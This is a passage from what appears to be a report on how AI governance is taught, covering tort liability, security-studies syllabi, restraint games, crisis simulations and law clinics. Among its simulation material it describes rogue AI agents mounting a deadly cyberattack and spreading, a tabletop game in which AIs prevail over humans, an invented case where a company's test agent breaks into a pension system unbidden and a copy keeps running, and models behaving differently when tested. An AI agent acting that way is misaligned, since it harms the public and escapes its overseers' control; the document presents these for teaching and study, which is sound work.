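Other critics think tort law should have a smaller role. Weil was responding to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), in which van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung treat it mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan goes further and calls liability "actively perverse" in certain respects. Society relies on developers to discover what their models can do, and the worry seems to be that developers have less reason to look for dangers if the findings could help someone sue them. Ramakrishnan wants government institutions or neutral experts to investigate models in advance.

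Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could also make ordinary accidents more expensive to insure. Many victims already have health insurance, so customers would pay twice, through higher prices, for some of the same cover. This is a good objection to strict liability for everyday injuries, but it has less force against Weil's punitive damages, which are meant for risks that nobody can insure.

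Ramakrishnan's concern about discouraging investigation is probably the most serious for frontier models. Weil's proposal would work better alongside mandatory testing, since a developer couldn't then avoid liability by not investigating. The proposal is still a good seminar text because students can challenge each number and see how the legal rule changes the result.

### Organisations that prepare teachers and students

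Some training in this subject takes place outside degree courses. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) was formerly the Legal Priorities Project, which encouraged and informed Frazier's template. LawAI's five-day *Summer Institute on Law and AI* brought together about 80 American lawyers, law students and academics near Washington to study liability, insurance and the regulation of compute. Participants could also present their own work for comment. LawAI offered to pay for flights, rooms and meals, which makes it easier for people from less wealthy schools to attend.

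LawAI's *Summer School on Law-Following AI* was a smaller, two-day event for 10 to 15 early-career scholars, held in Cambridge, England, in June 2026. They discussed how to design AI agents that obey the law, including which laws an agent should follow and how it should judge whether an action is probably illegal. The topic is relevant to both sides of the syllabus dispute, because an agent that reliably obeyed computer intrusion law would be less likely to carry out either a small break-in or a large one.

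Frazier was also a director of the Center for Law & AI Risk, according to *Kevin Frazier*, a LawAI profile that predates his move to Texas. He was a LawAI research fellow in 2023, and Weil is now a senior fellow there, according to Harvard College (2026). Much of the legal work on catastrophic AI risk therefore comes from a small group of people who know one another. A teacher who builds a reading list from LawAI's network may need to look elsewhere for sceptics.

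At the University of Alabama School of Law, Yonathan Arbel leads a programme that emphasises AI safety as well as general questions about law and AI. According to the school's *AI Legal Studies* page, students can take part through courses, research projects and public symposia. The page also lists Arbel's work with Matthew Tokson and Albert Lin on regulating AI as a whole, but it doesn't give the number of students or a course schedule, so it is hard to tell how much is taught.

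Neither Alabama's page nor LawAI's announcements of the two events name a funder. Disclosure would be useful, especially when an organisation pays for future teachers to attend, because a funder's priorities can affect which risks those teachers hear about.

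## AI in security studies and international relations courses

Courses in security studies and international relations are mainly about how states threaten, fight and bargain with one another. Students learn about AI as a weapon, a source of power that states compete for, or something states might agree to limit. Teachers mostly explain it with theories developed for earlier weapons, especially nuclear ones.

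### What the courses cover

Krause (2026), in *Science, Technology, and International Affairs*, gives AI three or four of 15 weeks at Georgia Tech, compared with two for nuclear weapons. Students ask the same questions about every technology, including how it works, why it matters strategically and what governance exists.

Other courses give AI less room. Only one of the 19 units in *Emerging Technology and War*, an undergraduate course at the London School of Economics, is mainly about AI. Egel (2025) planned 28 sessions for *Arms Control and Disarmament* at the University of Georgia, including one on controlling emerging technologies. Arora (2026) spends four weeks on AI in *Markets, Models and Militaries* at the Jindal School of International Affairs in India, but one of those weeks is about markets.

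| Topic | Georgia Tech, autumn 2026 | London School of Economics, 2026–27 | Georgia, spring 2026 | Jindal, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Part of the AI weeks | One unit, shared with AI targeting | One session | Part of one week |
| Cyber operations | One topic | Three units | None | Information warfare, part of one week |
| Chip supply chains | One topic | One reading on US chip subsidies | One session on export controls in general | No separate week |
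| US–China rivalry | Great power competition in AI | One reading | No session on AI rivalry | Readings in the military week |
| International institutions | AI and internet governance | Nuclear non-proliferation | Most of the course | One week on AI governance |

All four courses admit undergraduates, so the table is a better guide to undergraduate teaching than to the master's programmes and staff colleges that train diplomats and officers.

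These plans include little on military decision support, which is software that recommends targets or actions and leaves the order to a person. The London unit includes AI targeting, and Arora lists an optional article on Lavender, a system that the Israeli army reportedly used to mark people in Gaza as targets. The topic deserves more time, because a ban on fully autonomous weapons might not cover such software. If the software suggests 120 targets an hour, an officer who approves each one has 30 seconds to check it.

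Catalogue entries give some idea of more specialised teaching. King's College London lists "Strategy and Artificial Intelligence" as a compulsory module among its online security courses. Columbia University's *AI & Conflict Prevention* is about using AI tools to anticipate political, economic and military trends, and its autumn 2025 class filled all 25 places. A spring 2026 course at the Harris School of Public Policy covers the competition for chips and data centres, and the minerals and energy they need. Stanford Law School covers chip supply, export controls and international institutions in one 90-minute class.

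### How AI fits into existing theory

*International Security* (Jun, 2026) teaches graduate students theories of deterrence, alliances and civil conflict, then applies them to nuclear proliferation, cyber conflict and AI. Students learn ideas that will remain useful as AI models change, but they also need to ask where a theory's assumptions don't hold for AI.

In a security dilemma, a state may arm only to protect itself, but its neighbours can't be sure of that and arm in response, which leaves everyone less safe. LSE assigns a 1978 article in which Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma is milder when defence is easier than attack and when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. States often can't make that distinction with AI, since a model that finds flaws in a country's own software can find the same flaws in a rival's. It is harder to say whether AI favours attack or defence.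 Arora's students begin the term with a 1984 article by Jack Levy, who doubted that scholars had defined the balance between attack and defence clearly enough for it to be useful.

In deterrence, a state discourages an action by threatening harm that would outweigh the gain. The London readings include Thomas Schelling's work on nuclear threats and an article on identifying who carried out a cyberattack, which a state must do before it can punish the attacker.

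Arora also assigns *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They argue that states can deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close to it. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but a state may not know how close a rival's AI project is to dominance, and could attack an ordinary data centre by mistake. Deterrence also assumes that someone chose to attack, so a threat against the US government would have done little to prevent the break-in at the Australian Medicare portal, which no official had ordered.

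**Arms control.** Egel's students start with Schelling and Morton Halperin's classic view that even enemies can cooperate to make war less likely, less destructive and less expensive to prepare for. They then read that states also use arms control to gain an advantage, for instance by limiting weapons in which a rival is strong. In the final paper, worth 20% of the grade, each student examines one emerging technology and makes two or three specific suggestions for controlling it. They present the paper as a poster at a nuclear research conference, where they have to defend their suggestions.

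A regime is a set of rules and expectations that states share on an issue, with or without a formal organisation. Stanford Law School assigns 56 pages on a "regime complex" for AI, meaning several overlapping institutions instead of a single global agency. It also assigns 60 pages on which parts of AI governance should be international.

LSE students also examine whether treaties change what states do. Their effect is hard to show because the states that sign a treaty against nuclear weapons may never have wanted them. The students read a study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, who tried to account for this and still found that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had reduced the spread of nuclear weapons. There is no comparable record for testing the effect of treaties on AI.

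### Two games about restraint

Jervis's article uses two simple games that a teacher can adapt to AI. In each, two states choose either to restrain their military AI programmes or to race. The first number in each cell is state A's payoff, the second is state B's, and higher is better.

The first game is the prisoner's dilemma:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
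| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraining. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and each gets 2, although each would get 3 if both restrained.

An agreement has to change these payoffs. Suppose inspectors detect a racing state with probability d, and detection costs that state a penalty of P. Racing now pays 4 − dP on average against a restrained rival and 2 − dP against a racing one. In both cases, restraint is at least as good if:

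d × P ≥ 1

The penalty must be at least 2 if inspectors catch half of all violators, and at least 10 if they catch only a tenth. No court can reliably fine a great power, so the penalty will often be that the other side starts racing too. If the payoffs are yearly, the violator then loses one point a year, the difference between 3 and 2. To be deterred, a state with a 50% chance of being caught would have to expect at least two years of renewed racing, and a state with a 10% chance would have to expect at least ten.

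The other game is the stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, though each could catch a hare alone:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here both states like mutual restraint best. If A thinks B will restrain with probability q, A's expected score is 1 + 3q from restraint and 2 + q from racing, so restraint is at least as good when q is 0.5 or more. When q is 0.6, A expects 2.8 from restraint and 2.6 from racing. When q is 0.4, A expects 2.2 from restraint and 2.4 from racing, so two states that both want restraint can end up racing because they don't trust each other.

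Verification can work in the stag hunt without punishment. Suppose A plans to race because it sees only a 40% chance that B is restraining. Inspectors who catch half of violators and never accuse an innocent state then find no violation by B. Out of 100 such cases, all 40 restrained states would pass inspection, and so would 30 of the 60 racing ones. A should now put the chance that B is restraining at 40 in 70, or 57%, which is enough for A to restrain too. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same finding wouldn't change A's choice, because A would still do better by racing against a restrained rival.

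Both games leave out companies, which build most advanced AI and may race even when their governments prefer restraint. Middlebury's *Artificial Intelligence and International Security*, a seminar on the balance of power between governments and technology companies, would help fill that gap. The games also omit the possibility that one year of racing gives a state such a large lead that nobody can punish it afterwards.

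Egel assigns an article by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare partly because monitoring good enough to expose cheating can also expose a state's military weaknesses.

Finally, the games leave out the possibility that a state loses control of what it builds. Suppose a state that races has a 10% chance of an accident in which it loses 10 points. The expected loss is 1 point, which cancels the advantage of racing in the prisoner's dilemma just as a penalty would. The effect is weaker if the rival's programme would probably cause the same accident anyway.

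### Testing the nuclear analogy

Krause introduces nuclear weapons early as a "reference point" for AI and cyber operations, while Arora covers nuclear deterrence only in week 14. The second lecture of Stanford Law School's course compares the governance of nuclear power, biotechnology and the internet, so students see the nuclear case as one precedent among several.

The analogy between AI and nuclear arms control is strongest for verification. A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are hard to make. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency compare a country's stocks with its records, using measurements, seals and cameras. The advanced chips behind a frontier model are similarly scarce and countable. Inspectors could estimate training compute from the number of chips and how long they run, much as they can estimate the output of a uranium enrichment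 plant from its centrifuges.

Small errors matter in both cases. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. At a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kilograms, or ten bombs' worth. If a country has 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second and hides 5,000 of them, the hidden chips running at full speed could reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations in under eight months.

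The analogy with nuclear material is much weaker once training ends. Inspectors can weigh enriched uranium and lock it up, but a trained model is a file. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Stealing a copy leaves the original in place, so counting chips won't reveal who has a copy.

It is also harder to tell what a training run is for. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to about 5% or less, while weapons typically use about 90%, so a sample can expose a violation. No equivalent measurement distinguishes a military training run from a commercial one on the same chips. Inspectors might need to see code or data, which companies and armies would both resist. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes slowly, but a treaty limit on compute, like the legal thresholds, would have to change as training methods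 improve.

Egel's students also read an article by Vaynman on how new technology can improve both monitoring and spying. A chip that reports its location to inspectors, for example, might help an enemy find a data centre. Just Security's reading list for teachers, *“In Focus” Syllabus Supplements* (2026), includes a legal analysis of Iranian attacks on Amazon data centres, which show that this danger is real.

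### Bringing the diplomacy of 2026 into class

Supplements like Just Security's list help teachers add recent events to a syllabus they wrote months earlier. The list has 29 articles, including some on the third summit on responsible military AI, US chip policy and Chinese distillation of AI models. But Just Security last updated it in August 2026, before the most important diplomacy of the year.

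In September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

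US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese leaders agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026).

Students could use the two games to judge how useful these steps are. If one country's AI agent breaks into the other's hospital computers, a quick explanation through the incident channel might stop the victim from mistaking an accident for an attack. That helps in a stag hunt, where the two sides race because they doubt each other. The channel helps much less in a prisoner's dilemma, because it doesn't penalise racing. An unwritten promise is weaker still, though it could lead to something the two sides can verify.

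Comparing the exact wording is also a good exercise. Ferraro and Jaffer assign the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might meet that standard by deciding where and when a weapon may operate, without approving each shot. "Human control" seems to require more, while "involved" could describe almost any role. Students drafting a joint US–Chinese statement would have to choose among these phrases and explain what each requires an officer to do.

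On 21 November, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft the text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The governments didn't decide whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

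Egel's course already includes a useful precedent, the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, but Adam Bower argues in an article listed on the syllabus that it still created international norms. Students could debate whether a weak agreement that includes the main military powers would protect more people than a strong one without them.

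They could also start drafting from the Red Cross position that Ferraro and Jaffer assign, which would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrict the rest. Krause's syllabus leaves the detailed schedule for later, so such an exercise would be easy to add.

### Whether "race" framing teaches rivalry

Many courses describe AI as a race. Krause writes that states "race to lead in AI", and King's College London's *Artificial Intelligence in National Security* covers how states compete in "the AI arms race". Stanford Law School requires students to read "The Real AI Race" and lists an article on the dangers of zero-sum thinking about the United States and China as supplementary reading.

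The objection is that students may learn to expect rivalry before they have examined whether it is inevitable. An official who assumes a prisoner's dilemma might reject an offer of restraint that would work in a stag hunt, and the other side could reasonably take the rejection as evidence of a race.

Some experimental evidence suggests that labels affect cooperation. In a 2004 study, Varda Liberman and colleagues had people play a prisoner's dilemma under two different names. About twice as many cooperated in the "Community Game" as in the "Wall Street Game". The experiment can't show how much a syllabus affects a future diplomat, because the players weren't negotiating for governments and a term of study gives students more to go on than a label.

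The rivalry is also real. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and the White House called its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". Students need to understand why governments think this way, and a course that took cooperation for granted would prepare them just as badly.

A better approach is to have students justify the payoffs before they solve a game. One group could argue that each government most wants a lead over the other, and another that both would prefer mutual restraint if each could trust the other to comply. Each group would need evidence, such as military budgets, export rules and what the two governments did after Shenzhen. Florida International University's *Seminar in Cyberspace and AI* could include this kind of argument, because its students explore the prospects for a tacit or formal rules-based order.

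## Simulations and crisis exercises

Simulations let students practise making decisions in a crisis, when officials may not know who attacked them and may have to act before they find out. In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, by contrast, both governments know what each outcome is worth to them. Organisers often call simulations tabletop exercises when players mainly talk through decisions, and wargames when the subject is armed conflict. Most documented exercises on AI crises were for officials and analysts, and it is hard to find a published account of one in a named degree course.

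### The parts of a simulation

A designer should start with the learning aim, because the rest of the simulation depends on it. A usable aim describes something a teacher can watch students do, such as "Students will decide whom to tell first after an AI incident", rather than "Students will understand AI risk". *Student-Designed Simulation* (Maertens and Cheli, 2024) separates aims about content, such as how an organisation works, from aims about process, such as how its staff reach decisions. Content aims need more preparation and process aims need more time for interaction, so a teacher who pursues both in a single class may achieve neither.

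Each player needs a job, a public position and a private goal. Students can then find out why a sensible person in another job disagrees with them. This fails when students play caricatures, such as a general who only makes threats or a chief executive who cares only about profit. Roles are harder to caricature when they have two conflicting goals and when students prepare. In *A Classroom Simulation of the Syrian Conflict*, Frank and Genauer (2019) had students write 300 words about the state or group they would represent and, just before negotiations began, another 300 on its interests.

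The starting facts should give players enough information to act but leave them uncertain. These facts also determine much of the outcome. In a tabletop exercise from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, some players act as governments and companies and one plays the AI. In one game, the US government was unusually competent and worried about AI. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In another, China had those traits instead, and the AIs won easily. Two games can't show which country matters more, but they suggest how much the designer's choice of starting facts affects the result.

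New information during the game makes students revise a decision they have already defended. But if every update makes matters worse, they may learn to choose the toughest option at the start. A scenario can also force students toward one conclusion, for instance if every team that trusts a company does worse as a result.

The teacher can decide the outcome of each move by judgement, from a table prepared in advance, or by rolling dice, as in the simulated cases at Suffolk. With dice, students learn that a good decision can still turn out badly. One player of two AI exercises complained that results depended on the game master's hurried rulings, so a prepared table is usually safer than judgement during play.

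In the debrief, students step out of their roles and compare what happened with the ideas in the course. Without a debrief, they may remember only who won. Frank and Genauer hold a group discussion and then require a 1,000-word paper. Maertens and Cheli set aside four 45-minute periods for the debrief, which is longer than their two-hour role-play.

### AI exercises with officials and experts

The American research organisation RAND has published some of the most detailed accounts of crisis exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs, starting in spring 2025, of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency. Players act as the US president's senior security advisers. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones and other machines has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second, set a week later,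 the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are still spreading.

The players' recommendations depended heavily on whom they blamed. They thought an attack by China might require preparing for a conflict over Taiwan, while a runaway agent would require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. A government can't easily do both, so players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have taken over.

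The exercise can't show how likely such an attack is, because Smith and colleagues chose loss of control as the explanation in advance. The players also weren't typical of a real cabinet. Across the four runs, current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places and analysts filled the rest. RAND discloses that gifts from Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both long concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, helped fund the work.

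Other exercises in RAND's series produced similar disagreements. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, found that players' advice on artificial general intelligence (AGI) depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting lead wanted a more aggressive response, even if this meant bypassing normal government procedures. A teacher could apply this result by asking students to write down their definition before the game starts.

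Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, report on a scenario about AI and biological threats. The resulting proposals included better biological surveillance and early warning. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report using the same format in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members facing a crisis that AI had made possible.

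Full-day exercises are also common. In spring 2025 the Canadian think tank CIGI and the office that supports Canada's cabinet brought together people from government, universities and business. According to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, they concluded that governments should start assessing the hardest scenarios immediately, though CIGI calls the findings preliminary.

Intelligence Rising, in which players represent states and AI developers, has a longer record. Its facilitators drew on 43 games over four years and concluded that AI races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. These conclusions are reasonable, but some of them probably result from the game being designed around a race.

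Most of these organisers wanted to find out what governments need, so their reports record players' opinions about policy rather than what the players learned. Teachers can still borrow the formats. The organisers of the *AGI × Animals Wargame* first ran the *AI 2027* exercise unchanged to understand how it worked, then wrote their own three-hour, four-round scenario. RAND's two-hour format is easier to fit into a course because players don't have to prepare.

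### A 90-minute class scenario

The following scenario is invented, but the 2026 break-ins at Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal make it plausible. It lets students practise deciding what to disclose, and to whom, before they know what happened. It suits 16 to 20 students in four teams.

In one exercise, an intruder breaks into the state pension system of a fictional country, Brevia, on a Sunday night and stops payments to 40,000 people. The intruder's traffic came from a data centre in another country, Arden, where an AI company rents space. Brevia suspects Arden's intelligence service. The two countries have a channel for reporting AI incidents, but neither has used it. Each team gets this scenario and a card with a secret.

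| Team | Public position | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Brevia's government | Arden must explain the attack | An official ignored a warning about a leaked password in March |
| Arden's government | It ordered no attack | Its army uses the same company's AI model |
| The company | It is investigating | Its monitoring raised an alert nine hours before Brevia noticed, and nobody read it |
| International AI incident office | It offers a neutral investigation | It needs Arden's money next year |

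The office can send experts and publish findings, but it can't force anyone to cooperate. Teams may send each other notes or meet in pairs.

| Minutes | New information | Main choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Starting facts and secret cards | None yet |
| 10–25 | None | Brevia can accuse Arden, use the incident channel, or block all traffic from Arden, which would cut two hospitals off from their records. The company can pause all its agents or keep them running |
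| 25–40 | Update 1, for the company only: its own test agent broke in with the leaked password, and nobody told it to | The company can tell Brevia, tell only Arden, or keep checking |
| 40–55 | Update 2, for everyone: a newspaper reveals that Arden's army uses the model, and Brevia finds a copy of the agent still running | The company has a shutdown tool that needs full access to the pension system. Brevia can accept it, ask the office to supervise, or try alone. Arden decides whether the company may share its logs |
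| 55–65 | Update 3, for everyone: the result of the shutdown | The two governments try to agree on a statement of at most 100 words |
| 65–90 | Debrief | None |

The teacher rolls a six-sided die to decide whether the shutdown works. It works on a three or higher if Brevia and the company cooperate, but only on a five or six if Brevia tries alone, so cooperation doubles the chance of success. If the shutdown works, the copy stops but Brevia loses a day of payment records. If it fails, another 60,000 people go without their pensions.

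The joint statement has to cover what happened, who will pay, and whom the company must tell next time. The company and the office can suggest wording but can't sign it. The ten-minute limit is deliberately short, and failing to agree is an acceptable result.

The newspaper story does more damage if the company has stayed silent than if it has already explained the breach, because silence gives Brevia good reason to suspect Arden's army. To show students that openness doesn't always help, a teacher with two groups could change Update 1 for one of them, so that the logs show Arden's intelligence service gave the order. The company then has to choose between hiding an attack and exposing its own government.

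Five questions are enough for a 25-minute debrief:

1. When did each team decide whether the breach was deliberate, and on what evidence?
2. What would Brevia have done at minute 25 if it had seen the company's logs?
3. Would the company have had to report this breach under California's or New York's law, and would Brevia have heard about it?
4. Which results came from the die or the teacher's assumptions, and not from a team's decision?
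5. What did you argue in your role that you don't believe?

Students could then write a 500-word memo advising Brevia on a better reporting agreement. The teacher should grade the memo's reasoning and ignore how well the team did in the game.

### Syria in Australia, Haiti in Lausanne

Frank and Genauer built their Syrian simulation for an introductory course with 550 students at the Australian National University, and the course used it in 2017 and 2018. Students met weekly in sections of 15, so about 37 separate versions of the conflict could run at once. Each student received one of 15 roles at random, including states, armed groups and international organisations.

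The simulation lasted 11 weeks. Students first applied each week's topic to their own role, for example by asking how domestic politics limited what their government could do. They then spent two weeks negotiating over aid, a ceasefire, sanctions and a political transition. Teaching assistants ran each section using a weekly guide, which helped keep the simulation consistent across sections.

Simulating a real war makes the theory concrete, but it can distress students with a personal connection to the war, and some may not want to represent a violent group. Frank and Genauer suggest presenting the case as material for analysis and telling students whom to contact if they feel uncomfortable. The same advice would apply to an AI exercise about an attack on a student's home country.

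At the University of Lausanne, Maertens and Cheli had 20 master's students write a simulation, which eight practitioners then played for two hours in Geneva. The scenario was set after a fictional disaster in Haiti, and emergency responders and development workers swapped roles.

The students had a term to prepare the event. They chose a field, researched the people who work in it and presented a summary in week 5. Outside experts commented on their outline in week 7. The students handed in a full set of draft documents in week 11, rehearsed with volunteers a week later and then ran it. The project took about a third of the class time and needed two teaching assistants, who shared a 40% post for six months.

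This design would suit AI governance well. Students could write an incident for staff from a regulator and an AI company, who would swap jobs for two hours. To write a believable role for the regulator, students would have to find out what it can order a company to do. The hardest part might be recruiting the players. Maertens and Cheli had difficulty finding emergency workers because of the war in Ukraine, and an AI regulator's staff could be just as busy after a real incident.

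### Whether students learn more

Students often enjoy simulations and feel more confident afterwards, but neither enjoyment nor confidence shows that they know more. The Lausanne evidence comes from a class discussion, comments from the practitioners, and essays that the students knew their teachers would read. One student expected the knowledge to last longer than what people learn for an exam, but nobody tested this.

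Frank and Genauer describe their design but don't measure what students learned. The course had enough sections to be well suited to an experiment. If half the sections had spent the same weeks discussing Syria in the ordinary way, the teachers could have compared exam answers from two groups of about 275 students.

Better evidence comes from a 2008 experiment by Daniel Druckman and Noam Ebner, which Maertens and Cheli summarise. Some students designed a simulation about negotiation, some played one and some heard a lecture. The designers had the best results across 86 measures of learning and motivation. If the methods worked equally well, about four of these measures would still reach the usual 5% significance level by chance. Higher motivation also doesn't show that students learned more. Still, the result gives teachers a reason to let students write part of a scenario, such as the role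 cards or an update.

In Chad Raymond's less encouraging 2010 study, a role-playing simulation in an introductory international relations course had no statistically significant effect on exam scores or on students' ratings of the teaching. An ordinary exam may miss skills that a simulation teaches, such as how to bargain with incomplete information, but a teacher who argues this needs another way to measure those skills.

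The length of a simulation may also matter. Frank and Genauer cite a survey of 27 course simulations in which only six lasted a whole semester, although earlier researchers had expected longer ones to teach more. Results from an 11-week project are therefore weak evidence about what a 90-minute class can teach. A single session is easier to justify as practice in making decisions under pressure than as a faster way to teach facts.

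### AI models as players and game masters

A teacher who is short of players could use an AI model to fill some of the roles. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) tested how closely models play like people, comparing 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Human and simulated teams faced the same crisis between US and Chinese vessels near Taiwan and chose from 21 actions over two moves. For each simulated team, a single model wrote the discussion among all six players and then the team's decisions.

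For 16 of the 21 actions, there was no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose them. The same was true of ten actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. When a team's first move was meant to calm the crisis, the experts still chose aggressive action next about 65% of the time, compared with 86% for GPT-4o, though the experts' figure could be anywhere from 50% to 78%.

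For teaching, the models' discussions were a bigger problem than their choices. The simulated advisers made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing every adviser as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the decisions. Students playing against such a team would learn little about how people's backgrounds and personalities affect a crisis.

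These models are now several generations old, and Lamparth and colleagues expected better ones to have more realistic discussions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes another early experiment, in which models chose from 27 actions over a simulated 14-day crisis and all of them escalated at first. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes sophisticated reasoning by frontier models in simulated nuclear crises, so the wooden discussions of 2024 are probably a poor guide to current models. But articulate models don't necessarily play realistically, and they may behave differently when tested, as the title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) suggests.

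Some newer studies have no human players for comparison. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), for example, covers eight AI models bargaining over Greenland, in a design that called for 3,840 games. It proposes policy students as a comparison group. A class could play the same game, with its eight possible actions, and compare its choices with the models', which would teach students about both bargaining and model evaluation.

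AI models can also run the simulation. In one free prototype, a single player faces an election misinformation crisis while an AI game master writes the story and controls all the other characters. This costs little and needs no scheduling, but the prototype's makers question whether a single player can experience what happens when several people act at once, and whether an AI should judge the results. In the pension scenario, a model could safely write the newspaper story or answer questions as a minor official. The teacher should keep control of the secrets, the outcome rules and the debrief, because a model that makes up a new fact could change the lesson without anyone noticing.

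## Clinics and practicums that produce real policy work

In a clinic or practicum, an outside client may act on students' work, so a bad decision can hurt people in a way that it can't in a simulation. Students have written about AI for a state attorney general, a governor, a federal election agency and the committee that drafts the rules of evidence for American federal courts. Some of their recommendations later appeared in bills or draft rules, but it is hard to show that the students' work was the reason.

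### How a project works

The teacher who runs a law clinic usually chooses its clients, looking for organisations that can't easily pay a law firm and questions that students can answer in a term. The teacher also checks for conflicts of interest, because a clinic can't help a job applicant sue a software company while another of its teams advises that company. The clinic and the client then agree in writing on what the students will deliver and when.

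Students do most of the research and drafting. In a law clinic, a licensed lawyer on the faculty supervises them and is professionally responsible for the result. The supervisor of a policy school practicum often isn't a lawyer, so the team can recommend a policy but shouldn't give legal advice. The client can publish the finished work, adapt it or ignore it.

When students represent a client, they argue for the client's position. For example, Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic filed a comment in 2022 for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, according to the clinic's *Regulatory Comment* page. The comment urged the US Department of Education to protect LGBTQI+ students from discriminatory technology. A student who disagreed with the group would still have had to make its case or ask for another project.

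Students who advise a government body should set out the evidence and the options, including ones the officials may not like. In 2024 the Washington State Attorney General's Office asked the University of Washington's Technology Law and Public Policy Clinic to do background research for the state's AI task force. The University of Washington School of Law's *UW Law Students Help Shape Washington's AI Policy* describes how eight students divided the work under Professor Jevan Hutson. One summarised civil rights laws and how agencies enforce them, and another built a spreadsheet of state AI bills that had passed, stalled or been vetoed. Others studied foreign regulation or collected examples of harm, such as wrongful arrests after faulty facial recognition.

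Students can also comment on a proposed rule in their own names, as ten law students at Syracuse University did in the 2025–26 academic year. This lets them choose their own position, but they have no client to tell them how the problem looks in practice.

### A comment on a proposed rule, step by step

On 15 August 2025 the federal judiciary published proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence for comment. Under the existing rules, an expert witness's opinion must rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods. The rules are less clear about what test applies when a party presents an AI program's conclusion without an expert, for instance through a police officer who ran a facial recognition search but does not know how the program works. The new rule would have applied the same test to such evidence.

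**Deadline.** U.S. Courts (2025) gave the public until 16 February 2026 to comment, which is about six months.

Syracuse University College of Law students, directed by Professor Todd Berger, tried several AI models as substitutes for expert witnesses and debated the results, according to the college's *College of Law Students Contribute Comment on Proposed New Federal Rules*. This was a good use of their time, because rule drafters can do little with a comment that only expresses concern.

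The students opposed the proposal. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), they feared it would create a "low-friction pathway" for chatbots' expert-like conclusions to reach a jury in writing. They wanted a rule that excludes generative AI's opinions unless a qualified human expert presents them in court.

People file comments through a government website, where anyone can read them. The students' comment is listed two places before one dated 16 February, so they probably filed close to the deadline.

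When a federal agency makes a rule, it must consider the public comments and respond to the significant ones. A comment is significant, roughly, if it makes a point that, if correct, would be a reason to change the rule. A court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored such a point, so one well-supported objection can matter more than a thousand copies of the same letter.

That duty comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, which doesn't cover the courts, so it didn't bind the evidence committee. The committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, still summarised the 59 comments on Rule 707 and answered some of them. Brooklyn Law School's Incubation and Policy Clinic had argued that the rule was premature and too broad, that it required too little human oversight, and that existing rules would do for now. Capra replied that one of those rules, Rule 106, doesn't exclude evidence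 at all. The clinic had also suggested adding guidance to the official notes on existing rules, which the committee can't do without amending the rules themselves. A supervisor who knows the procedure should catch such mistakes before filing.

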